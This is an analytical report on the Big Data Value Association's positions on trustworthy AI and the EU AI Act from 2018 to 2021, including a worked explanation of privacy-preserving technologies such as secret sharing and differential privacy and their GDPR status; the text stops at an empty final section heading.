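# The Big Data Value Association's positions on trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

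## The association and its first positions on trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2020

The Big Data Value Association (BDVA) is a Brussels association of companies, research institutes and other organisations that work with data and artificial intelligence. It dates from 2014, when it became the European Commission's private partner in a publicly funded big data research programme. Since 2021 its legal name has been Data, AI and Robotics (DAIRO). BDVA also advised the Commission on regulating AI, and much of that advice concerned "trustworthy AI", an EU policy term for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. Some of its members build or sell the systems that such regulation covers, and others take part in EU-funded research, so readers have reason to ask how far BDVA argued for rules that suited its members.

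### Members and money

BDVA had access to the Commission through a public-private partnership, in which the Commission funds research under an agenda it writes with an industry-led association. The two sides signed the Big Data Value partnership on 13 October 2014. BDVA's members drafted a strategic research agenda and revised it occasionally. The Commission used the agenda to help choose topics for its calls for proposals, and groups of firms and institutes, including BDVA members, applied for the grants. A board of BDVA directors and Commission officials met once or twice a year, and the two sides exchanged information every two weeks between meetings.

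Daniel Alonso, a senior technical lead at BDVA, put the whole programme at €2.5 billion in *Europe must ensure that data and AI generate clear economic, societal and strategic value*, an interview with HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers. *Big Data Value ecosystem*, a report in the Commission's research database, CORDIS, counted more than 65 projects worth €500 million. Private money would account for the difference, since the contract committed industry to invest four euros for every public one. By the end of 2018, companies had reported investing €1.57 billion against €201 million of public funding, or about €7.80 for every public euro. However, BDVA collected these figures itself, in a survey that about 41% of 296 companies answered, and firms may have spent some of this money on big data even without the partnership.

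The association had about 200 members in 2019 and more than 230 by the time of BDVA/DAIRO's *Response to the European Commission's proposal for AI Regulation* (2021), which calls it "industry-driven". That description is slightly odd by headcount, because research organisations made up 50% of the membership, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) 28%, large companies 16%, and public bodies and non-profits the rest, according to BDVA and euRobotics' *Joint Vision Paper for an Artificial Intelligence Public Private Partnership (AI PPP)* (2019). BDVA was therefore never simply a business lobby. Universities have few products that would need safety checks, but they benefit when the EU spends more on AI research. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Sonja Zillner, who led the work on BDVA's research agendas, ran a programme on trustworthy AI at Siemens, according to BDVA/DAIRO's list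 of editors. Members do much of their writing in task forces, one of which, etami, later produced the 2025 market analysis of trustworthy AI.

### From ethics guidelines to a law

The EU moved from voluntary ethics guidelines to binding law on AI in about six years. The European Commission set out its strategy in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* in April 2018, and in June it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group). The group's 52 members came from academia, industry and civil society, according to a summary by the British trade body techUK, *European Commission takes forward expert group's AI guidelines*. The Commission asked them for two documents, one with ethics guidelines and one with recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

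The Expert Group put a draft of the guidelines out for comment in December 2018 and published the final version in April 2019. It named seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The Commission gave the guidelines its backing in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but they bound nobody.

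The Commission's White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020 set out options for regulating AI, chiefly mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and a voluntary label for all others, and invited public comments. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Cambridge researchers Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) welcomed the attempt to build an "ecosystem of trust". The consultation closed on 14 June, according to *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

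In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2025), noted. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Before anyone sells or uses such a system, it must pass a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act also creates regulatory sandboxes, in which firms may develop or test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision and guidance. Several of the Expert Group's seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency, became legal duties for high-risk systems. An older law,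 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still governs personal data.

BDVA published its first papers on AI before there was a legal text to amend. In them, it set out what trust in AI is good for and who should establish it.

### The position statement of November 2018

BDVA set out its first general position on AI in the ten-page paper *Data-Driven Artificial Intelligence for European Economic Competitiveness and Societal Progress* (Zillner, Gomez and colleagues, 2018). The paper addresses EU institutions and national governments, particularly the people there who plan AI policy, research programmes and funding instruments. It combines policy advice with a bid for a role in funded research. BDVA argued that because recent breakthroughs in AI had come from data-driven methods such as deep learning, Europe's success in AI would depend on its strength in data. In its view, this made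 BDVA the obvious "Data for AI" partner in any European partnership on AI.

The economic case relies on forecasts. Zillner and colleagues expected more than 16 zettabytes (16 trillion gigabytes) of useful data by 2020, and they cited a prediction by the market research firm IDC that AI would support 40% of all digital transformation initiatives by then. They also put data growth at 236% a year from 2013 to 2020, which can hardly be right, since it would multiply the volume nearly 5,000 times in seven years. The broader point that data was growing fast and AI needed it still holds.

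The statement's abstract makes this case without mentioning trust, ethics or regulation. BDVA's community covered those themes at length in a version expanded for a book in 2021. That version draws on the EU's 2020 data strategy and on a research agenda that did not exist in 2018, so the two texts should be kept separate. The 2021 version says that European values, such as privacy safeguards and equal opportunities, may become the "trademark" of Europe's data products, and it treats laws enforcing those values as a competitive advantage instead of a restriction.

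The European Commission had already made this argument in April 2018, when it wrote that the EU's approach, based on its values, created a "competitive edge". The telecoms association ETNO used similar language in its comments on the Expert Group's draft, where it saw a potential advantage for AI "Made in Europe". BDVA took little risk in repeating the view of the Commission, its main funder, so the passage is weak evidence that BDVA's members wanted strict rules.

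It is also open to a serious objection. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy think tank, denied that a European system of AI ethics would set European products apart enough to win global market share. It argued that the EU would have more influence over AI ethics worldwide by leading in the adoption of AI. The think tank disliked much else in the guidelines, including their demands for transparency, but it was right to question the commercial argument. For ethics to be a selling point, customers must care whether a system is trustworthy, be able to tell, and accept a higher price or a less capable product in return. A law does not give European firms an edge at home, since American and Chinese firms that sell in the EU have to obey it too. European firms could still gain from a head start in complying, or from a preference among buyers elsewhere for products that meet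 European rules, but BDVA's early papers offer no evidence for either.

The 2021 version is more concrete on ethics. It notes that deep neural networks can fail when someone manipulates their inputs or in unfamiliar situations, and it concludes that in critical applications people should be able to learn how a system reached its result. The explanation should cover the input data and the reasoning behind the use of the algorithm, but the algorithm itself may stay secret. This is a sensible compromise for a company with trade secrets, and it might well satisfy a customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, but an auditor who suspects that the stated reasons are not the real ones would need more. The text also doesn't specify which applications are "critical", although the rule's effect depends almost entirely on that definition.

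The same 2021 version states that privacy-preserving technologies, which let people analyse data while limiting what anyone learns about the individuals or firms behind it, all make AI systems more expensive and more complicated. BDVA had already published a paper on these technologies, *Trends, existing solutions and recommendations for privacy-preserving technologies* (Araujo, Crespo Garcia and colleagues, 2019). The 2021 version also states that nobody yet knew how to divide liability among several autonomous systems that keep changing, and it proposes regulatory sandboxes and test sites for working out new legal and ethical norms.

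### Industry-led trust: the vision paper of March 2019

By the time the Expert Group finished its guidelines, BDVA was preparing its next partnership. The Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI had called in December 2018 for an industry-led AI partnership to grow out of BDVA and the European robotics association, euRobotics. The two associations signed an agreement that month and published a joint vision paper in March 2019.

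BDVA and euRobotics divided European AI into three parts. The first, a "European AI Framework", covers fundamental rights, value for business and society, and policy, regulation, certification and standards. The second covers technologies, from sensors and data analysis to decision-making and physical action. The third covers skills, data and places to experiment. Citing the Expert Group, the two associations said that rights such as human dignity and equality should serve as high-level requirements for every AI innovation. They did not explain how an engineer would turn a right such as human dignity into a testable property.

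To address that problem, BDVA and euRobotics proposed that the partnership seek "an industrially led approach to developing trust in AI" through trustworthy design, validation and certification. They reasoned that AI would reach everyone only if people trusted the companies that supply it, the technology, the handling of data, and the organisations that set standards and test products. The last item is an important admission, because a certificate is only as trustworthy as the body that issues it. Yet the paper does not propose an independent supervisor, penalties or a way for people harmed by a system to complain. The partnership would guide regulation and standards and give policymakers an industry viewpoint "that balances the commercial with the societal".

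There is a good case for giving industry a large role in this. Companies know how their systems fail, and in 2019 few public authorities had staff who could have written a test for a neural network. EU product safety law has long relied on technical standards that industry engineers help to draft. The weakness is that the same firms would then define trustworthy design, check it and profit from the certificate. Whether that is acceptable depends on who outside the arrangement could overrule it, which the vision paper does not address.

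### The research agenda of September 2020

The joint agenda went through two consultation versions, in June and September 2019. The research networks CLAIRE, ELLIS and the European Association for AI (EurAI) joined the work on it. The third version, the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (2020), drew on more than 400 contributions, according to CORDIS.

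The partners now gave regulation much more attention. They named it first among their main concerns, ahead of infrastructure and public acceptance, and listed uncertainty about it among the obstacles to the use of AI in Europe. The AI, Data and Robotics Partnership said that the law was unclear on liability, the right to an explanation, access to data and trustworthiness, and that many organisations worried about compliance. It expected the lack of a common European legal framework to slow the growth of companies. This is an argument for a law, or at least for a single one across Europe. A firm that sells in many countries may well prefer one demanding rulebook to 27 vague ones, so regulation can also serve its commercial interest.

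The agenda presents trust as a condition for adopting AI. The partners warned that unfounded mistrust would slow uptake, and that markets could also suffer where people did not understand the technology's real limits, as with self-driving vehicles. To their credit, they treated excessive trust as a problem too, but the damage they described was to markets. Their list of the groups that make up the AI economy defines a citizen as somebody "who will or will not develop trust" in these technologies, and does not include in that definition any rights citizens have against a company that uses AI on them.

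This agenda repeats the argument that AI built on European values would raise trust, and that trust would create a stronger market. The AI, Data and Robotics Partnership published many market figures alongside this claim, including an IDC forecast that the EU's share of world spending on AI would rise from 15% in 2019 to 18% in 2025. These figures measure spending by buyers in Europe, whoever the seller is, so they are not evidence that European suppliers gain from being trustworthy.

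A summary that BDVA's community published in 2021 describes the agenda's plans for regulation in more detail. The partnership would promote standards and certification, encourage testing in sandboxes, advise on rules that created "unnecessary barriers to innovation", and help to assess the impact of policy changes. According to the summary, regulation is the main means of promoting AI adoption wherever machines interact physically with people or handle private data, but existing rules can also hinder adoption.

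Peter Werkhoven, chief scientist of the Dutch research organisation TNO, endorsed the agenda in a statement at the front, but wrote that governments should settle the legal and ethical limits of autonomous systems rather than leave this to designers, suppliers and owners. He added that governments would hold back AI's potential if they only prescribed what it must do, and he wanted them to specify goals and put a value on different outcomes. This is a more demanding role for the state than any in the previous year's vision paper.

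### The Expert Group and the White Paper

The computer scientist Nozha Boujemaa sat on BDVA's board from 2015 to 2019 and was vice-chair of the Expert Group. Zillner and colleagues also listed her as a contributor in November 2018, a month before the Expert Group released its draft. She could easily have carried ideas between the two bodies. But she was one of 52 experts, and her dual role does not show that any passage of the guidelines came from BDVA.

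Among other associations, CLAIRE published a response to the draft and reported that many of its members had submitted their own, while ETNO asked the Expert Group to build in proportionality and respect existing law. It is unclear whether BDVA submitted formal comments.

BDVA responded to the White Paper in May 2020. The text of the response is not readily available. The only point known from it, which BDVA/DAIRO repeated a year later, is that standards can carry international best practice and so build trust and confidence in AI products, services, tools and processes. Standards matter because EU product laws usually state requirements in general terms, and a firm that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet them. Whoever writes the standard therefore decides much of what the law requires in practice. BDVA was well placed to take part in that work, since it already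 had a formal liaison with the international committee on AI standards and was seeking an agreement with the European standards bodies. Its preference for standards fits the hopes for certification expressed in the vision paper, but this one point doesn't show what else BDVA asked for or whether it accepted the White Paper's mandatory requirements.

BDVA also stood to gain from the plan it was commenting on. Besides options for regulation, the White Paper contained an investment programme, in which the Commission promised to set up a new public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics. BDVA and euRobotics had been preparing this partnership since 2018, and they and their research partners submitted a detailed application for it at some point between September 2019 and September 2020. BDVA's interest was public and may not have affected its advice, but it gave the association a reason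 to stay on good terms with the Commission. That may have counteracted any wish among its companies to attack the coming rules. The partnership went ahead in 2021, with BDVA as a founding member of the association that runs it.

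## The 2019 paper on data protection and privacy-preserving technologies

BDVA's paper on privacy-preserving technologies, *Data Protection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came out 17 months after the GDPR took effect. Its editors were Tjerk Timan of TNO and Zoltán Mann of paluno, a software research institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The contributors worked for universities and for companies such as IBM, Philips and Atos, and took most of their examples from EU-funded research projects. Some described their own projects, which makes the paper well informed but also a little promotional.

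### A conflict over purpose

BDVA's paper began with a conflict between data protection law and data science. The law requires an organisation to have a clear purpose before it processes personal data, but analysts often explore data to find one. A hospital that tests patients' blood to treat them may discover years later that the results predict kidney failure, but it could not have told the patients about this use at the start. Large datasets add another problem, because data about things can reveal facts about people. A machine's power consumption may show who was operating it, and a lorry's movements show when the driver takes a break. BDVA warned that fleet operators might withhold data because they could not tell which data was personal.

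Most privacy-preserving technologies solve only part of this. They restrict who can see the data, but a hospital that analyses encrypted records for a purpose it never disclosed still has a legal problem. Joint computation is also poorly suited to exploration, because the participants have to agree on the calculation before they run it. Data protection authorities have since become more flexible about scientific research. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, in April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines that accept "broad consent" where researchers do not yet know all their purposes, provided that they have safeguards in place. Because the guidelines cover scientific research, they help a university hospital more than a retailer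 looking for patterns in its customer records.

### Three trends in research

BDVA saw research moving towards user control, automated compliance, and joint analysis without sharing raw data. On user control, it described PAPAYA, a project building a "privacy engine" to let people state how an organisation may use their data and exercise GDPR rights such as erasure. BDVA acknowledged that there was no agreement on what control over one's data should involve. Better privacy settings also do little for people who have no realistic alternative to the service.

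SPECIAL, the paper's main example of automated compliance, worked on "sticky policies", machine-readable rules that travel with the data. If a customer agrees to the use of her location for navigation but not for advertising, the software records this when it collects the data and can later block the advertising department's request. This directly addresses the conflict over purpose. BDVA also reported the objection that laws are open to argument and change with society's views, so programmers cannot simply write them into code. The objection matters most when analysts want to explore the data, because software can enforce "no advertising", but deciding whether a new use is close enough to the one the customer accepted takes legal judgement.

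On joint analysis, BDVA described MUSKETEER, a project developing a platform for companies to train a model together while keeping their data on their own premises. The platform would offer several modes with different levels of protection and different computing requirements. MUSKETEER's researchers also wanted to estimate how much each company's data improved the model, so that the group could divide payment fairly.

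### How the four techniques work

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to one another. A common method is to split each number into random pieces, called shares. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare disease they treat in total, but none wants to reveal its own figure. They agree to work "modulo 1,000", which here means keeping only the last three digits of any sum.

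Hospital A has 120 patients. It picks two random shares, 417 and 902, and then chooses 801 as the third so that the three add up to 2,120, which counts as 120. It keeps the first share and sends the other two to B and C, one each. The other hospitals do the same with their own counts.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (120 patients) | 417 | 902 | 801 |
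| Hospital B (85 patients) | 333 | 648 | 104 |
| Hospital C (230 patients) | 76 | 519 | 635 |
| Sum, last three digits | 826 | 69 | 540 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,435, so the total is 435, which equals 120 + 85 + 230. Hospital A has seen one random number from B and one from C. It can subtract its own 120 from the total and work out that the other two have 315 patients between them, but it cannot tell how many each has.

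The technique protects the inputs to a calculation but not the result. Helminger and Rechberger's *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR* makes this distinction central to its legal analysis. If B and C share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 435 and find that A's count is 120. No cryptography can prevent this, because the total itself makes the subtraction possible. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) contain a similar case. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and another report shows that five of them together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

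The example also assumes that everybody follows the rules, since a hospital that announced a false sum would make the total wrong. Some protocols detect cheating and stop, but *CryptDough* (2026), which presents an engine for this kind of analysis, notes that protection against a cheating majority has the highest overhead. Addition is fast because each party can do it alone. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, which slows down complex tasks such as training a neural network.

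Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it cannot read. With a suitable scheme, a server can combine the encrypted values of 120 and 85 into an encrypted 205, which only the holder of the key can decrypt. Partially homomorphic schemes handle one kind of operation, such as addition, while fully homomorphic ones handle any calculation but need far more computing power. PAPAYA combined homomorphic encryption with two-party computation so that an outside server could classify encrypted data with a neural network. To make this practical, the researchers had to redesign the network around simple linear operations.

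Differential privacy protects the result. An analyst adds random noise, so that any published answer would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing. Formally, a randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and any set of answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one patient's presence can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.11. The hospitals could achieve this by adding noise that shifts their total by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a total of 435, but it would be twice the size of a count of five. The noise would hide any single patient, but B and C could still estimate A's count to within about 10. It would therefore do little to protect the numbers of a hospital that regards them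 as a business secret.

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the training data in one place. A coordinator sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own records and returns the updated parameters. The coordinator averages these, usually giving more weight to participants with more records, and starts another round. The returned parameters can still reveal something about the records, so engineers often add multi-party computation to hide each participant's contribution, or differential privacy to add noise to it.

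### Limits in 2019 and progress since

BDVA acknowledged that multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption were so slow that they suited only small parts of a calculation, and that multi-party computation was still at a low level of technical readiness. Paul Koster, a Philips researcher on the SODA project and a contributor to the paper, said that uptake was slow because the technology was unfamiliar and the software immature. Small companies lacked expertise and money. BDVA also described a vicious circle in which tools improve through use, but companies wait for them to improve before using them. In a later interview with paluno, Mann said that some approaches were still not fully developed and made applications slower or harder to use.

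According to CORDIS's *Scalable Oblivious Data Analytics*, SODA ended in December 2019 after making substantial gains in speed and producing six demonstrators, including one that estimated patients' risk from chronic heart failure. Helminger and Rechberger later judged that privacy technologies could handle company-sized datasets, but that many businesses avoided the most effective ones because they could not predict the legal consequences.

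By 2025 and 2026, the technologies' maturity depended heavily on the task. Differential privacy, used in the 2020 US census, and federated learning, used in Google's phone keyboard, had been in large-scale use for years. Companies were selling multi-party computation, which works well for totals and simple statistics. More ambitious uses were still mostly confined to research. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) covers 62 works that apply multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption to cars and traffic, but the number of research papers is a poor measure of how many drivers benefit. In November 2026, *SecDVA* (2026) presented a new method for valuing data under multi-party computation, close to what MUSKETEER had set out to do seven years earlier.

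### Whether encrypted data is still personal data

Legal uncertainty was a large part of the problem, and one statement in the 2019 paper made the law sound simpler than it was. BDVA reported that SODA relied on multi-party computation to keep data secure and regarded the encrypted data as "de-identified". The GDPR has no such category. It covers personal data, which normally includes pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, but it does not cover anonymous data. If "de-identified" data fell outside the GDPR, hospitals could pool patient records with few legal constraints. SODA's lawyers were more careful in *GDPR meets Crypto*, which described encryption as one of several conditions for anonymisation and said only that the right combination of methods "might even lead to anonymised data".

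The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several of these people complained that nobody had told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) established that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The data falls outside data protection law in Deloitte's hands only if Deloitte can neither reverse the coding nor identify people by cross-checking other information, as the legal blog Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains. The SRB still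 had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the data was personal for the SRB when it collected the comments.

The case concerned coded comments, not secret shares, but the same reasoning probably applies. A hospital that splits its patient records into shares still holds personal data, since it has the originals. A company that runs one of the servers sees only random numbers, and for that company they may be anonymous. This partly supports SODA, but the EDPB's draft guidelines narrow the exception considerably:

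- A company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must judge the data from the hospital's point of view. If the data is personal for the hospital, it is personal for the company too.
- Data can be personal for someone who could realistically identify people with another party's help. A contract that forbids the server operators to combine their shares is only a supplement to technical protection, and does not count as a legal prohibition.
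- Organisations should not call data "de-identified" if anyone in it is still identifiable.

The EDPB's draft rule on outsourcing is stricter than an earlier reading of the GDPR by Helminger and Rechberger. They considered a hospital that sends scans to a company for classification by multi-party computation, so that the company sees neither the scans nor the results. They concluded that if the GDPR's application depended only on whether the company itself could identify anyone, it would not cover the calculation, and the hospital and company would not need a data processing agreement. Under the EDPB's draft, they would need one.

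Whether the GDPR applies also depends on the result of the calculation. Helminger and Rechberger imagined one authority with a list of vaccinated people and another with a list of people who have diabetes. If the calculation gives the second authority the names on both lists, it learns which people with diabetes have been vaccinated, and the GDPR plainly applies. If it gives only the number of matches in a large database, it need not transfer any personal data.

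SODA's claim, as BDVA summarised it, was therefore too broad. It holds only for an independent party that has meaningless shares, has no realistic way to obtain the rest and receives no personal data in the result. In its guide *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?*, Roseman Labs tells customers to treat secret shares as personal data, even though it sells multi-party computation and would gain from saying the opposite. The law may still change. The EDPB took comments on its draft until 30 October 2026, and the Commission put forward its own reading of the ruling in its Digital Omnibus proposal, which the Council rejected, according to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026).

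### Sandboxes, research money and standards

BDVA made three recommendations: regulatory sandboxes, continued support for research and deployment, and technical standards. The request for research support was self-interested, since BDVA's members applied for such grants, but poor tools and low use reinforce each other, which is a reasonable case for public money. Koster gave the most useful advice on how to spend it. He said older privacy tools mainly needed help with adoption, while multi-party computation needed more research alongside early trials. BDVA wanted the standards to clarify which technique suits which problem, and this would help small companies most.

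The sandbox proposal was the boldest of the three. BDVA proposed secure data environments, certified by data protection authorities, where companies could train algorithms on real data. A company using one would no longer have to prove, during experiments and tests, that it had all the security measures the law requires. In a sensible version of this idea, the operator would demonstrate the environment's security once, so that a start-up with ten employees would not have to repeat the work.

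BDVA did not say who would be liable if the data leaked. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies, and certification does not reduce its responsibility. The EDPB notes that the CJEU has held that such an organisation can be jointly responsible even for data it cannot access. A start-up that chose what to train in the environment would therefore probably remain liable, and exempting it would require a change in the law.

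Such a change would have to move the risk to somebody else. The operator could take it on, but would then want to charge for it or restrict the experiments. A hospital that supplied the records would be a poor choice, because it would answer for tests it did not design. The data protection authority would also be in an awkward position, because it would have to investigate a breach in an environment it had certified. If none of them were liable, the patients would bear the loss.

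It is also unclear when a test ends. In his interview with paluno, Mann asked whether someone could draw conclusions about individuals from a model trained on their data. If a model memorises a patient's record during an exempt experiment and reveals it a year later in a commercial product, the harm occurs after the testing phase but results from it.

### Adjusting the GDPR

BDVA called the GDPR a major step towards stronger protection of personal data, but said lawmakers "should not hesitate to make necessary adjustments" if serious risks to Europe's technology industry materialised and parts of the regulation weakened competitiveness. It did not say which parts it meant, how to measure the damage or which protections should stay regardless. Such a loose condition would be easy to invoke, because almost any compliance cost makes some company less competitive.

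BDVA also wrote in the paper that large companies usually have the means to adopt privacy-preserving technologies but often oppose them, and that fines "unfortunately" did not scare them much. This is surprising because BDVA's contributors included employees of IBM and Philips. The claim about fines is also in some tension with the sandbox recommendation, where BDVA wrote that the GDPR's obligations and enforcement created a "frightening situation" for companies.

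Both descriptions may be accurate, because a fine that would ruin a start-up can be a minor expense for a multinational. If so, the remedy would be more help for small companies and tougher enforcement against large ones. BDVA recommended the help but not the tougher enforcement, and the adjustments it contemplated could have relieved large companies too.

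## The 2021 response to the AI Act proposal

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, BDVA had a legal text to comment on for the first time. In its response of 4 August, BDVA/DAIRO supported regulating AI by risk and called the proposal "a big step in the right direction". The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* listed four objectives for the law: safe systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investment and innovation, effective enforcement, and a single market. BDVA gave particularly strong support to legal certainty. It also made many requests, some of which would have weakened the law while others would have added to it.

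### Workshops and editors

BDVA held three workshops in June 2021. The first, on 7 June, collected views on the proposal. The second, on 18 June, dealt with a separate position paper on industrial and trustworthy AI, and the third, on 30 June, consolidated the feedback. Almost 150 members took part, and ten editors drafted the text in July:

- **Research bodies (five):** Natalie Bertels and Katerina Yordanova of imec/KU Leuven, Freek Bomhof and Tjerk Timan of TNO, and Ray Walshe of Dublin City University
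- **Companies (three):** Roberto Di Bernardo of Engineering Ingegneria Informatica, Norbert Jastroch of MET Communications, and Sonja Zillner of Siemens
- **BDVA's secretariat (two):** Ana García Robles, the secretary general, and Mattia Trino, the operations manager

Researchers made up half of the editors, as they had of the membership in 2019, and the text clearly reflects their concerns. BDVA's announcement of the response, BDVA/DAIRO's *Towards a European AI regulation*, warned of the burden on small companies and on research and education organisations but did not mention large companies. However, most of the relief BDVA asked for would have applied to firms of any size, so both Siemens and start-ups stood to gain.

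The response reads like a compilation of workshop comments. BDVA offered exact wording for one request and only half a sentence for others. A few of the requests conflict. For example, BDVA urged policymakers to update the law's annexes proactively to protect citizens from new threats, but it also wanted exceptions for particular sectors and wanted industry to have a say before any change to the law's scope.

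### Lighter duties

The proposal defined an AI system partly by its techniques, which an annex listed as machine learning, methods that use logic and encoded knowledge, and statistical methods. BDVA objected that even the simplest search, sorting and routing algorithms could count as AI, and it suggested a definition closer to those in technical standards. It was right about the wording but overstated the consequences, because the main duties applied only to high-risk uses. They would have covered a routine that ranks job applicants, but not one that sorts songs by title. They rightly covered even simple hiring tools, because a formula that deducts points for career breaks can disadvantage mothers as effectively as a neural network can.

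BDVA also asked for a research exemption. Academics often publish models on sites such as GitHub under open licences, and a company may later build one into a product. BDVA worried that publication alone might count as putting a system on the market, which would make the academic responsible for its compliance. It wanted a provision like the GDPR's for research, with separate rules for joint projects with companies or hospitals. The request directly served BDVA's research members, but it was also reasonable, because a doctoral student who uploads a model cannot control who uses it, and the company that sells the product is much better placed to test it.

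The proposal required the datasets behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large dataset is free of errors. Radiologists disagree about scans, for instance, so some labels in a medical dataset will be wrong however careful the developer is. BDVA proposed that developers make "adequate efforts" to ensure that their data is sufficiently relevant, representative, error-free and complete. Unavoidable errors justify relaxing the requirement for error-free data, but this wording also relaxed the requirement for relevant data. Developers choose which data to use, so they can avoid, for example, training a system for hiring nurses on the records of engineers.

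BDVA suggested suspending the data rules in Article 10 for a short fixed period so that firms could introduce new AI services and find out whether they were biased. It offered clinical trials as a model and said that accessible ethics commissions should be in place first. Following that model would require more safeguards than BDVA seems to have intended. Before a drug trial, researchers do laboratory work, a committee approves the plan, and patients give their consent. BDVA mentioned the committee but not consent. A job applicant rejected by a biased system during the suspension would lose the job without having agreed to take part in a test.

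BDVA's last request in this group was to replace repeated conformity assessments with process-based certification. Under the proposal, a high-risk system needed a new assessment after every substantial modification, which BDVA predicted would burden SMEs and discourage innovators. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants and makes a substantial change to it every three months would need four new assessments a year. Under BDVA's scheme, a certifier would examine how the company chooses data, tests for bias and approves releases, and the company could then update its software without a new assessment each time. BDVA left the criteria for later and did not say who would issue the certificates.

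A certified process would probably catch many mistakes and might encourage companies to release improvements sooner, but even a good process can produce a bad system. Under Recital 128 of the adopted Act, a modification is substantial when it may affect the system's compliance or when the system's purpose changes. The old assessment is least informative in these cases. BDVA's warning about "excessive testing and audits" also needs qualifying, because most providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act assess their own products. For them, a new assessment means repeating internal checks and updating documents, which takes time but does not require an outside auditor.

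### Stricter rules

Other requests would have increased companies' duties. BDVA pointed out that the proposal did not explicitly require measures for fairness and non-discrimination in high-risk systems. It argued that good data was not enough, because bias also comes from social inequalities and from how people use a system. A bank could train a fraud detector on representative data and still treat customers unfairly if it ran the software only in poor districts. BDVA suggested that lawmakers consider rules to distinguish legitimate from unfair bias, and admitted that researchers had no established practice for dealing with bias in general.

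BDVA also wanted the law to mention metrics for data quality, accuracy, robustness, fairness, interpretability and computational complexity. Metrics would make vague duties testable, but fairness has several competing measures. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. With perfect predictions, the bank would approve 60 and 30, so the approval rates would differ. If it instead approved 45 in each group, it would have to refuse 15 people who would repay and lend to 15 who would not. If the law required only "a fairness metric", someone else would have to decide which result is fair, and BDVA expected standards bodies to do much of that work.

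BDVA called for "fully auditable AI" but also raised intellectual property issues. It asked for rules on who owns a model and how to manage models legally as data products, and it wanted lawmakers to take account of the Trade Secrets Directive when they gave authorities access to datasets and source code. Confidential inspections can allow audits while protecting intellectual property, and BDVA did not ask for a right to refuse access. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a federation of digital technology companies and national trade associations, went further and wanted access to source code only as an absolute last resort.

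### Clearer rules and public money

In many of its comments, BDVA asked what the proposal meant. It asked whether a pre-trained image model needs its own assessment if a company buys it and builds it into hospital software, and who is liable if the model fails to comply. It also asked what counts as a failure, given that any predictive system will sometimes be wrong, and when a trained model passes its "best before" date. BDVA considered the risk categories too coarse for companies to classify their own products, and it noted that the proposal did not explain how the Commission would check high-risk systems from outside the EU.

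The overlap with the GDPR was a more serious problem. The AI Act proposal encouraged developers to gather rich and representative data, while the GDPR required them to collect as little personal data as possible and eventually delete it. BDVA also repeated its 2019 point about having to state a purpose in advance. To check whether its lending model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which it would normally have no right to record. Lawmakers later allowed providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. They otherwise left data protection law unchanged, as recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes clear.

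BDVA also asked for money to implement the law, train staff, support SMEs and build testing facilities. Its most useful idea was for governments or sector regulators to develop trusted, independent datasets for evaluating models, because companies were testing their models on their own data. BDVA also recommended investment in networks of testing centres, and gave as examples the Big Data Innovation Hubs and the i-Spaces, a label that BDVA itself awards. It cited a Franco-German initiative on industrial AI, which it had already joined, as a model for coordinating standards. Existing centres may well be the cheapest way to give small companies the testing facilities they need, but BDVA was recommending its own partners.

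### Exemptions and common rules for sandboxes

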